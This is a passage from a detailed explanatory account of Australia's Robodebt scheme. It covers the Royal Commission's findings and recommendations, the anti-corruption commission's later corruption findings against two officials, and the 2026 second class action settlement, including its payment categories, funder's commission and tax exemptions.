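When Justice Murphy approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he thought Robodebt was probably an enormous blunder, and he had seen little evidence that officials knew averaging was unlawful. In 2023 a Royal Commission that had read far more of the government's papers reported "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden.

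A royal commission is a public inquiry with legal power to demand documents and question witnesses. Labor had promised one into Robodebt before it won the 2022 election. That August, the new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to run it. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, puts the budget at about $30 million, less than half the cost of the earlier royal commission into the banks.

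### What Holmes could demand

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices requiring information and 180 requiring documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents in response. Holmes heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. She delivered her report of more than 990 pages on 7 July 2023, and the government published it the same day.

Everyone who examined the scheme before the Royal Commission had seen only part of it. A tribunal member had one person's file, and usually nobody from the Department of Human Services attended the hearing. The Ombudsman could ask for documents, but the departments hid some important ones. The lawyers in the class action came closest to seeing the whole scheme, but they settled on the day the trial was due to begin, and neither side had planned to call ministers or senior officials.

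Holmes could compare one department's emails with the other's and then question the people who wrote them. For example, she investigated Clayton Utz's draft advice of 2018, which DSS never finalised. Allyson Essex, the DSS manager who had ordered the advice, said she had told her colleagues Nathan Williamson and Brenton Philp about it. Williamson said he had not known of it until November 2019. Philp did not recall hearing of it, and pointed to a November 2018 email in which Essex had given him the background to Robodebt without mentioning the advice. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission believed the two men. It suspected that Essex had "dithered" for months until she left DSS.

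The Royal Commission had to rely on documents for much of its case. It said it had quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what happened was "so lacking". Parliamentary privilege, which restricts how other bodies can use evidence about Parliament's proceedings, also limited what Holmes could take from the Senate's 2017 inquiry and from an audit of the same period. She could make findings about people but had no power to convict them.

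### Savings, and the price of admitting a mistake

Holmes traced the scheme to a government that wanted savings from welfare and to public servants who were prepared to go to remarkable lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The original proposal was "precisely responsive" to the agenda that Scott Morrison, as Minister for Social Services, had set out in public and in private meetings. Friction between the departments made scrutiny harder. DHS was reluctant to share details of the proposal with DSS, and sometimes dealt directly with DSS's minister.

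This explains how the scheme began better than it explains why it survived. By 2017 officials had another motive, because anyone who admitted the legal problem would have to explain why they had not raised it earlier. According to the Royal Commission, Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS, had stated in 2017 that the scheme raised no "significant legal issue", and had not advised her superiors to get an independent opinion. When Renée Leon became secretary and asked whether the scheme was lawful, the Commission said, a frank answer would have exposed Musolino to criticism and possibly discipline.

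A similar difficulty arose at DSS because Kathryn Campbell had run DHS until September 2017, when she became secretary of DSS. DSS received the Clayton Utz draft a year later, and the Royal Commission thought Essex must have realised that the advice would be "highly problematic" for Campbell.

Leon herself misled the Ombudsman in 2019, though the public could not have known it at the time. In February, Michael Manthorpe, then the Ombudsman, sent her a draft report on how DHS had carried out his office's earlier recommendations. Part of it discussed whether the scheme was lawful. On 8 March Leon replied that the legal position was "not uncertain", and that publishing this part might influence the court in Madeleine Masterton's case. Five days later Manthorpe told her that he would remove the passage.

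On 27 March the government's lawyers advised that Masterton would probably win. Two days later Manthorpe sent Leon the final report, without the passage on legality. Leon did not correct what she had told him. The Royal Commission found that her statements were misleading and that her real purpose had been to avoid public and political scrutiny.

### The watchdogs

Holmes named four institutions that had failed to present "any hindrance" to the scheme: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and access to government records.

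That judgment describes the result fairly, but it groups together quite different failures. The tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging, yet DHS had kept using it. The departments had also deceived the Ombudsman and kept their legal problems from the Office of Legal Services Coordination. Stronger powers would have helped the Ombudsman most, but they would have done little to stop a department from continuing a practice after losing at the tribunal.

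Holmes also doubted that institutional reform would be enough. She wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day", because ministers set the culture of the public service. She wanted politicians to stop setting taxpayers against welfare recipients. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had gone on national television and told people with welfare debts, "We will find you, we will track you down". He added that they might end up in prison.

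### Early 2017

According to the Royal Commission, the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. The government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. Instead, ministers attacked people who complained and maintained that the way DHS calculated debts had not changed.

The finding does not excuse earlier conduct, but until late 2016 most of the people who knew about the legal problem worked in the two departments. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting false debts every day, and a minister could have found out what was wrong just by asking for the legal advice.

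About four in five online reviews took place after the scheme should have stopped or changed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites figures that DHS's successor gave the Royal Commission: 220,439 reviews under the first online system, which ended in early 2017, and 928,751 under the two versions that replaced it. The figures exclude the manual programme of 2015 and 2016, and not every review produced a debt.

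### The net cost of $565 million

The usual figure for what Robodebt cost the government comes from page 401 of the Royal Commission's report, which subtracts estimated savings of $406.196 million from estimated costs of $971.391 million. By these estimates, the government spent about $2.39 for every dollar it saved. Both amounts are less precise than their three decimal places suggest, because they are estimates. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out the calculation on the day the report was published, as recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

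The net figure also covers only the government. The Royal Commission accepted that there were wider costs to the economy and society but did not try to measure them, so the figure excludes the hours people spent looking for payslips, as well as illness and lost work. It also predates the second class action settlement. The true cost was certainly higher, but nobody has produced a reliable total.

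### Recommendations on automation and debt recovery

Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Wherever a department automates decisions, the Royal Commission wanted three protections:

- People affected should have a clear way to seek a review.
- The department's website should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works.
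- The department should make its business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

The last of these, letting outside experts read the rules, would probably have made the most difference to Robodebt. An expert would have seen that the system used an average whenever it lacked fortnightly earnings, and could then have tested it on invented incomes, as the statistician Noel Cressie later suggested. A right of review already existed, but most people never used it.

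In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Its auditors would examine the technology as well as fairness, bias and ease of use. The body could look for a faulty method without waiting for a complaint.

Both recommendations have a gap because Robodebt was not always automated. In 2015 DHS staff raised averaged debts by hand, and in 2018 an officer decided to raise Deanna Amato's debt after a short calculation. If a new law covered only decisions made by a computer, a department could avoid it by having an employee apply the same bad rule.

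Under recommendation 18.1, Services Australia would write a comprehensive debt recovery policy that incorporated the guidelines consumer regulators issue to commercial debt collectors. Staff would not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless the law expressly allowed it. They would also have to respond to hardship and give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before referring it for recovery.

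The pause would have helped Ms C, the student in the Ombudsman's 2017 report, whom a collector pursued while she waited for a reassessment. For people who never knew about their debts, and whom the pause would not have helped, the duty to allow a challenge before referral matters more, provided that staff first make sure they have received the notice.

Recommendation 18.2 would restore the six-year time limit on recovering welfare debts, which Parliament removed in 2016. Holmes saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors. A limit would also mean fewer people had to prove what they had earned long after they had thrown away the evidence.

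### Why there are 56 recommendations and also 57

The government formally accepted all 56 recommendations in November 2023, some only "in principle", meaning that it agreed with the aim but preferred another way of achieving it or wanted more time to consider it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet listed several commitments, including a legal framework for automated decisions, stronger powers for the Ombudsman and a revived Administrative Review Council.

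The Royal Commission had counted 57 recommendations. Its last proposal, unnumbered and under "Closing observations", was to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release. Holmes thought the government should keep such a document confidential only if it could identify a public interest in doing so. The government treated the proposal as an observation rather than a recommendation, which let it accept every recommendation while rejecting this proposal.

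Its reason was that ministers and officials speak more frankly when they know their advice will stay private, and that Cabinet needs to present a united front after a decision. This is a serious argument, but Robodebt is a poor example of it. Officials told Cabinet's committee in a confidential document that DHS would not change how it calculated overpayments. Because the document was confidential, the people outside government who could have recognised that statement as false did not see it.

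The response was also a political document, in which Labor ministers blamed their opponents in the former government for Robodebt while acknowledging serious failings in the public service. They rejected a claim by former Cabinet ministers that the government had stopped the scheme once it learned of the problems, and the evidence supports them. But their statement that the scheme ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful is too simple. Eight days before the court made its orders in Amato's case, the government instructed staff to stop relying on averaging alone, and it had consented to the court's orders.

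### What the ministers said in reply

Most of the ministers said their officials had not told them. The Royal Commission accepted this in part.

**Christian Porter**, who succeeded Morrison as Minister for Social Services, said that someone should have told him about the barrister Peter Hanks's July 2017 criticism of the scheme. The Royal Commission agreed that the departments had mishandled the matter. But it found that Porter "could not rationally have been satisfied" that the scheme was lawful, and that he should at least have asked DSS for its legal advice.

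**Alan Tudge** also thought officials should have considered raising Hanks's argument with him. The Royal Commission criticised him mainly over things he did know, including that at least two families had linked a suicide to the scheme.

Michael Keenan relied on a briefing that described the scheme's legal basis as "sound". The Royal Commission accepted that DHS had briefed him badly, but thought he had enough reason for doubt to make his own inquiries.

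Stuart Robert claimed credit for ending the scheme. The Royal Commission's chronology supports him on one point, that he did not learn of the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October 2019, although Services Australia had received it on 24 September. Leon was responsible for that delay and for much of the five months it had taken to brief the Solicitor-General. The Royal Commission did not think she had acted in bad faith.

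The Royal Commission nevertheless did not accept that Robert had acted "quite as promptly as he professes", and found that Leon took the first steps to end the scheme. Leon said Robert had responded to the legal opinion with "Legal advice is just advice" and later promised to "double down". The Commission thought his memory of the first conversation was flawed but attached no significance to the remark. It found that he probably did say "double down", meaning that the government would look for other ways to recover debts and would not apologise. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020.

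### The sealed chapter and the public service findings

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a separate chapter and asked the government to keep it sealed, so that publicity would not prejudice any trial. She sent the relevant parts to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the Australian Public Service Commissioner, the heads of several agencies and the Law Society of the Australian Capital Territory, which regulates lawyers there.

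The public service inquiry finished first. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached their conduct obligations 97 times between them. It named the two former DHS secretaries, finding 12 breaches by Campbell and 13 by Leon. Both had left the public service, so the Commission could not demote or fine them.

The totals are a poor guide to responsibility. Leon has the higher number, although she inherited the scheme and took the first steps to end it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had learned of information pointing to illegality and "did nothing of substance". Her solicitors argued that she had not chosen to ignore Hanks's criticisms, because her department's lawyers had never proposed that she act on them. The Royal Commission replied that her lack of interest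 was the problem.

The rules had been unclear about whether the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads such as Campbell and Leon. In Recommendation 23.7, the Royal Commission asked Parliament to make clear that the Commissioner could do so, and to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against officials who had left the public service.

### The NACC refuses, then reconsiders

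The NACC received referrals of six people on 6 July 2023, less than a week after it opened. Eleven months later, it decided not to investigate any of them. According to *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025), the NACC thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest.

The NACC gave several more specific reasons. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC believed the Royal Commission had already fully explored the conduct. The NACC could decide whether that conduct was corrupt but could not punish anyone. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the NACC also thought a new inquiry was unlikely to find significant new evidence.

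The Inspector who oversees the NACC then examined the decision. The NACC's head, Paul Brereton, had a perceived conflict of interest involving one of the six, and the Inspector found that he had not sufficiently removed himself from the process. The NACC asked Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the decision. Ground News' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that his review cost $1.14 million and led the NACC to open an investigation.

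That investigation began on 4 April 2025, 21 months after the referrals. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, with Nettle as her chief adviser. Brereton took no part and did not see drafts of the report, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

### Two findings of corruption

The NACC published its results on 11 March 2026. The six people were:

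| Person | Position at the time | Main criticism by the Royal Commission | NACC finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | DHS general manager | Set out to mislead Cabinet about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | DSS deputy secretary | Hid the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | DHS secretary | Stayed silent about the misleading Cabinet proposal | No corrupt conduct |
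| Catherine Halbert | Senior DSS official | Helped to mislead the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | DHS chief counsel | Did not ensure that the Ombudsman received draft legal opinions | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

The finding against Withnell is narrower than the Royal Commission's. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that he always intended the scheme to rely on averaging and deliberately told two DSS officials that it would not. But Kilgour was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. She thought that two of his DHS colleagues might have persuaded him by 26 February 2015 that the scheme did not need new legislation, and that the circumstances might make him less morally culpable.

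Wilson's case concerned DSS's two replies to the Ombudsman in 2017. Kilgour found that she had intentionally left the 2014 advice out of the first reply and had known that the explanation in the second was misleading.

### Why the NACC did not refer them to prosecutors

Kilgour wrote that both cases would have been suitable to refer to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. The possible offences were dishonestly influencing a public official and giving false or misleading information.

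The best evidence against Withnell and Wilson was what they told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), but its statute barred prosecutors from using those answers against them in a criminal trial. Withnell said he had rewritten the proposal to make it look as though there would be no averaging. Wilson admitted that she had probably left out the 2014 advice. She also said a DSS colleague had asked, in late 2015 and 2016, whether they should warn the minister that the scheme might need legislation. The NACC considered their earlier evidence to the Royal Commission admissible, but too weak by itself to prove either case beyond reasonable doubt.

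In 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate partly because it expected to find little new evidence, but its investigators later questioned more than 40 witnesses and obtained admissions that the Royal Commission did not have. The NACC was right, however, that an investigation would lead to no punishment. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it made no new recommendations because the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's proposals on budget submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

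### Two verdicts on Morrison

The NACC and the Royal Commission disagreed most directly about Morrison. He had signed a minute that mentioned a change in the law, but the proposal he took to the Cabinet committee a month later no longer needed that change. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why.

Kilgour did not accept that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) quotes her as writing that ministers were expected to rely on their departments and on the budget papers. She blamed DHS and especially DSS for not telling him that the scheme still needed legislation.

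The two bodies were partly answering different questions. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, while the NACC had to decide whether he had been corrupt, and a minister can be careless without being dishonest. But the two bodies still disagreed, because Kilgour also rejected the view that he ought to have noticed the problem. Her reasoning is persuasive about his honesty but less so about his care, since he had signed the minute himself.

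Morrison also argued that the NACC had vindicated his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. The passage he quoted describes officers using it "as a last resort" after thoroughly examining the file. The Royal Commission had never disputed that officers sometimes did this. It disputed only that averaging without such an examination was established practice.

He added that the scheme was not implemented until after he had left the portfolio. The online system did begin later, in 2016, but DHS had started raising averaged debts by hand in July 2015, and he remained Minister for Social Services until that September.

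### The end of the investigations

In November 2024, the government first proposed publishing the sealed chapter (Dreyfus, *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter*, 2024). It published the chapter in March 2026, after the NACC had reported. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told Parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission had finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

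The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the Greens called the outcome "a slap on the wrist" and complained that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free". Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told a reporter the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 Centrelink had taken $11,500 from her bank account overnight, even though she had already agreed to a payment plan.

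## 2024 to 2026: the second settlement and compensation for harm

The Royal Commission made public many thousands of documents about Robodebt, which gave group members grounds to reopen the class action they had settled in 2021. The first settlement, which Justice Murphy approved, had paid nothing for illness, lost work or distress. On 23 June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach approved a replacement settlement worth up to $548.5 million.

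### The Knox appeal

On 23 September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the Federal Court for extra time to appeal against Murphy's approval of the settlement, by then more than three years old. In February 2025 they also asked it to accept new evidence. They argued that Murphy could not have found the settlement reasonable if he had known what the Royal Commission later uncovered, because group members would have had a real prospect of winning much more.

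The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, sent to group members in November 2025, says that their lawyers had not seen this evidence because it was not relevant to the original claims. This is hard to reconcile with the claim for exemplary damages that the applicants added in 2020, which alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully. In his judgment, Beach wrote only that the government had not disclosed many of the documents during the case.

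Knox and Mandell still needed the extra time, then a successful appeal, then permission to add a new claim to the class action, and finally a trial. Group members also risked having to repay the $112 million from the first settlement, until the government confirmed in about March 2025 that it would not ask for the money.

The court had set aside four days in August 2025 to hear the appeal, but the hearing never took place because the two sides agreed on terms in a mediation on 2 and 3 July. They signed a settlement deed on 3 September, and the government announced it the next day, according to The Adviser's *Robodebt victims set to share in record $475m settlement*. Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, called settling "the just and fair thing to do", but the government did not admit liability.

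SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* describes the appeal as successful, but this is true only of its result. Beach set aside the 2021 approval because both sides consented and no one else would be disadvantaged, so he did not have to decide whether Murphy had been wrong.

### Misfeasance in public office

The second settlement rests on a claim of misfeasance in public office, which was not part of the first. Misfeasance depends on what an official knew or chose to ignore and does not require a duty of care, unlike the negligence claim that Murphy had doubted. The applicants made the claim against the government over the conduct of a secretary, a deputy secretary, a general manager and the chief counsel of DHS, and a deputy secretary of DSS. They did not allege misfeasance by any minister.

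Beach set out four elements of the claim and warned that they "are not easily made out".

The official must have committed **an invalid act**, meaning one beyond their legal power. The government had long since conceded that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. But the five officials had not raised the debts themselves, so the applicants would probably have had to link each official's own conduct to the invalid decisions.

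The easiest element to prove was that all five were **public officers carrying out public duties**. They were public servants working on a government programme, and Beach saw no basis for arguing that they had acted outside the scope of their employment.

The official must have known that the act was unlawful, or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They must also have intended harm, known it was likely, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk. Beach expected much of the argument at trial to be about what the documents showed of each official's state of mind. The government's case was strongest on this point, especially for early 2015, when some DHS officers apparently believed that the law allowed averaging. Beach thought the claim was stronger from 2017, when the problems were plain and DHS carried on for more than two years. Since about four in five online reviews took place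 after early 2017, a claim limited to that period could still have covered most of the people affected.

Group members had to show that the misconduct had harmed them. The company funding the appeal pointed out that winning the first trial would not have decided how much each person had lost, which would have required further proceedings.

If the officials were liable, the applicants also had to show that the government was responsible for their acts. Beach thought this would have been "smooth sailing". An employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and ministers and Cabinet had approved the programme. The court could also have treated the officials' acts as the government's own.

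Beach found the settlement well within the reasonable range, given the risks and delay of a trial, though he did not put a percentage on either side's chances. The applicants' barristers supported it, as did the "contradictors", independent barristers whom the court had appointed to test it. Beach could rely on the Royal Commission's report when assessing a settlement, even though it was hearsay and opinion. At trial, however, the applicants would probably have had to prove the same facts again from documents and witnesses.

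The claim did not accuse any minister, but Beach criticised ministers in his closing remarks, which he described as personal observations. He wrote that a responsible minister does not find a public servant to take responsibility for the minister's own policy, or learn about that policy from a one-page document. Three months earlier, Kylie Kilgour of the National Anti-Corruption Commission had excused Scott Morrison partly because ministers were expected to rely on their departments.

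### Where the $548.5 million goes

The headline figure has three parts, and group members share only the largest. Three smaller amounts come out of it first:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Compensation sum | $475 million |
| Less the litigation funder's commission | $35 million |
| Less payments to eight lead applicants | $170,000 |
| Less the contradictors' costs | up to $130,000 |
| **Left for claims, before interest** | **about $439.7 million** |
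| Legal costs, paid separately | up to $13.5 million |
| Administration, paid separately | up to $60 million |

An independent costs referee assessed the applicants' reasonable legal costs at about $15.5 million, so the law firm Gordon Legal is receiving nearly $2 million less than it might have claimed. Any compensation money left when the scheme ends goes back to the government. In 2022, by contrast, Services Australia shared the surplus among the people it was paying.

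SBS reports that Robodebt has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements. If it was calculated that way, it overstates the cost, because it includes money the government was never owed. A better estimate adds the full $548.5 million for the second settlement to the Royal Commission's net cost of $565 million. The total is about $1.11 billion, nearly double the Commission's figure.

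### Who can claim, and for how much

Under the 2021 settlement, only people who had lost money by repaying an averaged debt received a payment. The new settlement also covers people who had an averaged debt but repaid nothing, or repaid no more than they actually owed. Judging by the group sizes in 2021, this makes roughly 84,000 more people eligible.

| Category | Debt | Fixed payment | Evidence needed for it |
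|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Averaged; the government recovered nothing | $1,000 | Some loss caused by the debt |
| 2 | Averaged; the government recovered some or all of it | $1,750 | None |
| 3(a) | Averaged, then recalculated; the person had paid more than the new amount | $1,750 | None |
| 3(b) | Averaged, then recalculated; the person had not paid more than the new amount | $1,000 | Some loss caused by the debt |
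| 4 | Never averaged | Nothing | – |
| 5 | A close relationship with a group member who died | None; individual assessment only | – |

People in categories 2 and 3(a) do not need to provide evidence to receive the higher payment because they paid money in response to an unlawful debt. Beach thought it very likely that this had caused them at least some stress and inconvenience. Anyone in more than one category is placed in the one with the highest payment.

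Group members had to decide whether to register while the amounts were still uncertain. The Federal Court of Australia notice gave a range of $750 to $1,750 for the higher payment and $350 to $1,000 for the lower one. The final amounts are at the top of both ranges.

Harold Baeck, the welder who spent months collecting records to correct his debt, would now be in category 3(b) if the original amount was calculated by income averaging. He could claim $1,000 if he registered and could show that those months cost him money or caused another loss the scheme covers.

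People in categories 1 to 3(b) can ask for an individual assessment instead of a fixed payment. They can claim for:

- **further financial loss** caused by the debt, such as lost earnings, but not the debt itself or interest on it
- **distress and inconvenience** that followed from a financial loss or physical harm, up to $20,000
- **personal injury**, including a recognised psychiatric illness, up to $50,000
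- **aggravated damages**, with no cap, if the way the government pursued the debt made the harm significantly worse
- **interest** on these amounts

The estate of a group member who has died can claim for the losses that person suffered, and for funeral costs if the debt materially contributed to the death.

The first settlement's formula did not account for the debt collectors' daily calls to Jordan Chadwick. Under the second settlement, an assessor could consider the calls and her distress if she registered and chose to have her claim assessed this way.

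### Relatives of people who died

Category 5 is for people who became ill because of a group member's death. The class action had not included them, so Beach had to let the applicants add them before he could approve payments.

A claimant has to establish several things:

1. The person who died belonged to one of categories 1 to 3(b), so had received an averaged debt.
2. The claimant was in a close personal relationship with them when they died.
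3. The debt materially contributed to the death.
4. The death materially contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness in the claimant.

The debt does not have to be the only or main cause of the death. This matters because people who died by suicide often had other difficulties too. But grief without a diagnosable illness does not qualify, however severe.

Jennifer Miller had trouble with the first requirement because she could not find out whether the debts of her son, Rhys Cauzzo, were calculated by income averaging. Under the new scheme, the government must give Gordon Legal its records of how it categorised each group member. Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose son Jarrad also died by suicide after receiving a Robodebt notice, spoke at the approval hearing, and Beach praised their courage.

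### Assessing harm one person at a time

In 2022 Services Australia could calculate a payment from its own records, using two dates and an amount. It had no record of how a debt had affected someone's health or job, so Gordon Legal has to collect that evidence from each person who asks for an assessment.

The claimant sends details of their losses with supporting documents. An assessor can request more information or arrange an interview, then decides what is more likely than not to have happened. Once assessors have decided all claims, reviewers check that similar cases received similar amounts. The claimant then gets a preliminary result and has 60 days to ask for a reassessment, which Gordon Legal also carries out.

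The current estimate for administering the scheme is $56.9 million. That is about $490 for each of the roughly 116,000 registrations in Beach's judgment, or nearly half of the lower fixed payment. Costs differ greatly between the two routes, because a fixed payment without evidence takes little work, while a disputed psychiatric claim may involve medical records, an interview and two decisions. The government pays these costs separately, so a slow or expensive assessment does not reduce anyone's compensation. Gordon Legal must report its spending every quarter and tell the court when it has used 80 per cent of the estimate.

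The government wanted to let other firms compete for the work. The contradictors agreed, on what they called a "very close balance", because the job was so large that even a small improvement might be worth the delay. Beach refused because Gordon Legal already had about 70 trained paralegals and knew the history, and because many group members were vulnerable and needed compassionate treatment. He worried that an accounting firm might favour "algorithmic procedures". His concern about delay was reasonable, but without a tender there was no competing bid to compare with the $56.9 million.

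Beach expected all fixed payments to be made by February 2027 and all assessed claims by the end of July 2028. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave slightly different dates, with fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and assessed payments starting in mid-2028. The dates for assessed claims are compatible if most of them are paid at about the same time. That would make sense, because Gordon Legal must reduce all of them proportionally if they total more than the money available, and it cannot know the total until it has assessed everyone.

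A large reduction in assessed claims looks unlikely. If, for illustration, 100,000 of 125,000 claimants took a fixed payment of $1,750, the $175 million total would leave about $265 million for the other 25,000, or around $10,600 each. Early indications were that most people would choose a fixed payment, and the applicants' lawyers expected to pay assessed claims at close to their full value.

### Registering, and proving old losses

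Most people had received their 2022 payments without doing anything. For the second settlement, they had to register by 6 March 2026, even if they were in a category that needed no evidence. People who did nothing received no money but were still bound by the settlement, so they lost the right to bring the same claims themselves. The Federal Court of Australia warned them of this in its notice.

Reports of how many people registered differ. Beach gave a figure of about 116,000 when discussing objections received by 6 March, the original deadline. He later accepted people who had registered late, up to 15 May, and reinstated 531 who had opted out of the class action. SBS put the number at about 125,000 on the day of the approval, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* repeated that figure in September. Most of the extra 9,000 therefore probably registered late.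 For 125,000 people, the estimated administration cost falls to about $455 each.

Beach gave a registration rate of 34.4 per cent but not the total he based it on. Based on the 2021 categories, about 478,000 people could have claimed, and 125,000 is about 26 per cent of them. On that basis, more than 350,000 eligible people will receive nothing from the second settlement.

One objector argued that poor or marginalised people, or those in difficulty, were unlikely to realise that they had to register, especially since they had not needed to before. Beach replied that registration suited the complexity of the new settlement. His reply is convincing for people who had to prove a loss or choose an assessment, but weaker for the roughly 394,000 people in categories 2 and 3(a), whom the government had already identified and, in most cases, paid in 2022.

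Paying everyone $1,750 automatically would have required about $690 million, far more than the $439.7 million in the fund. Dividing the whole fund equally would have provided about $1,116 each and left nothing for people with serious injuries, bereaved relatives or the other categories. The larger payments are possible only if most people do not claim.

The court had received 467 objections by 6 March, but only a small minority gave a reason that concerned the settlement. The main ones were:

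| Objection | Number | Beach's reply |
|---|---:|---|
| The total is too small | 15 | It is favourable, given the risks of a trial |
| Category 4 gets nothing | 5 | He understood the point, but it did not prevent approval |
| The notices were unclear or poorly distributed | 5 | No method of notifying people is perfect |
| Administration costs too much | 2 | The government pays separately and can monitor the costs |
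| People should not have to register | 2 | The new settlement is complex enough to require it |
| Gordon Legal should not run the scheme | 2 | It has the experience and knows the case |
| The evidence rules are too demanding | 1 | The administrator will take missing documents into account |

Beach did not treat the small number of objections as a sign that people were satisfied. He also thought the registration rate was "neither impressively high nor troublingly low", since many group members might struggle with any official process.

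Only one person raised the objection about evidence, but it deserved a full answer. The objector pointed out that many people had been too poor to see a doctor when they received their debts. A personal injury claim now needs support from a medical practitioner, although the illness may have begun up to a decade ago. DHS had once asked the same people for payslips from five years earlier. Having no records does less harm this time, because a person in category 2 can still take $1,750 and nobody can end up with a debt. But people who never sought treatment will find it harder to prove an injury, and they may include some of the worst affected.

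Category 4 members, whose debts DHS calculated from real pay details, complain instead that they are bound by the settlement but cannot claim under it. Beach considered this fair, as Murphy had, though his written reasons mostly refer back to his discussion with the contradictors in court.

### The funder's commission

Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits for a share of any winnings, had paid part of the cost of reopening the case. Its contracts with Knox, Mandell and some others entitled it to 20 per cent. It asked the court for 15 per cent of the compensation sum, or $71.25 million, to come out of the fund before anyone was paid. Few group members had signed a contract with the company, so Beach had to decide what would be just for everyone.

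The government and the contradictors preferred to start from what Omni Bridgeway had spent, about $5.9 million, and multiply it to reflect the risk:

| Proposal | Commission | Multiple of $5.9 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omni Bridgeway | $71.25 million | 12.1 |
| Government | $5.9 million to $35.3 million | 1 to 6 |
| Contradictors | $22.7 million | 3.8 |
| Beach's decision | $35 million | 5.9 |

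The contradictors used a multiple of five for money spent before the mediation and three for money spent afterwards, when the risk was much lower. Beach largely accepted their analysis of the risk but allowed more, partly because he also counted insurance premiums.

Omni Bridgeway's best argument was that the others were judging the risk with hindsight. When it agreed to fund the case in August 2024, nobody knew that the government would settle within a year. It put its possible exposure at $8.9 million, which later rose to $10.2 million. Beach accepted that no other funder was likely to have taken the case and that group members might have received nothing more without funding.

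But the company had not committed to the whole case from the beginning. It had promised about $2.3 million to get the first settlement set aside, and would also have had to pay the government's costs if that failed. It could end the contracts before a trial. Much of its spending came after the mediation had produced a deal. Beach concluded that 15 per cent would be out of proportion to these risks, although he agreed that Australian courts usually set such commissions as a percentage.

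The $36.25 million difference in commission matters less to most group members than its size suggests, because fixed payments would be the same under either commission, and even at 15 per cent the lawyers expected to pay assessed claims almost in full. If the claims do not use up the fund, some of the money saved on the commission will go back to the government.

Omni Bridgeway is challenging the decision, as Caulfield (2026) reported on 28 August. There was no reported ruling by early December.

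### Protecting the payments from benefit cuts and tax

Compensation can count as income for someone on benefits, and other laws can require people to repay part of it to the government. Without an exemption, some of the money would have gone back to the departments responsible for the harm.

Parliament dealt with this in the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), the government introduced the bill on 10 September, and it passed on 17 September and received royal assent the next day. It exempts fixed and assessed payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits. It also stops the government from recovering money under the compensation rules for those benefits and for the National Disability Insurance Scheme.

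The income tax exemption is separate from the Bill, although the Bill is often described as making the payments tax-free. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the government put the benefit rules first to avoid delaying payments, and proposed to legislate on income tax before the end of the 2026–27 financial year. Services Australia already tells people that they will not have to pay tax on the payments. Since fixed payments could begin in October 2026, some people may receive their money before Parliament passes the exemption.

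The payment is exempt from the income test, so recipients do not have to report it as income. They must still tell Services Australia about changes to their bank balances and other assets, even if the payment caused them, and these changes can affect their benefits.

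## 2023 to 2026: new rules for automated decisions and other miscalculated debts

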